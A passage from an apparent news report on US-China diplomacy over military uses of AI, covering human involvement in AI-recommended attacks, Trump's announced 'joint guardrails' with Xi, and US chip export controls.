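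It is also unclear what human involvement would mean. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. Without clear limits, he said, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. An officer who approves an attack in two seconds because a computer recommended it is only formally involved.

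Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", a change from his position in September. He said the problem with super intelligence was that "it may be too super". He did not say what the guardrails would cover or when the two governments would negotiate them.

Neither side has yet offered to slow down. The promise about military decisions leaves both free to train whatever models they like, and Bessent said the promise had nothing to do with their competition. The United States had tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, over the objections of two Chinese ministries. It may be trying to negotiate from strength, but China has little reason to discuss limits on training if it expects the controls to continue regardless of what it agrees to. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
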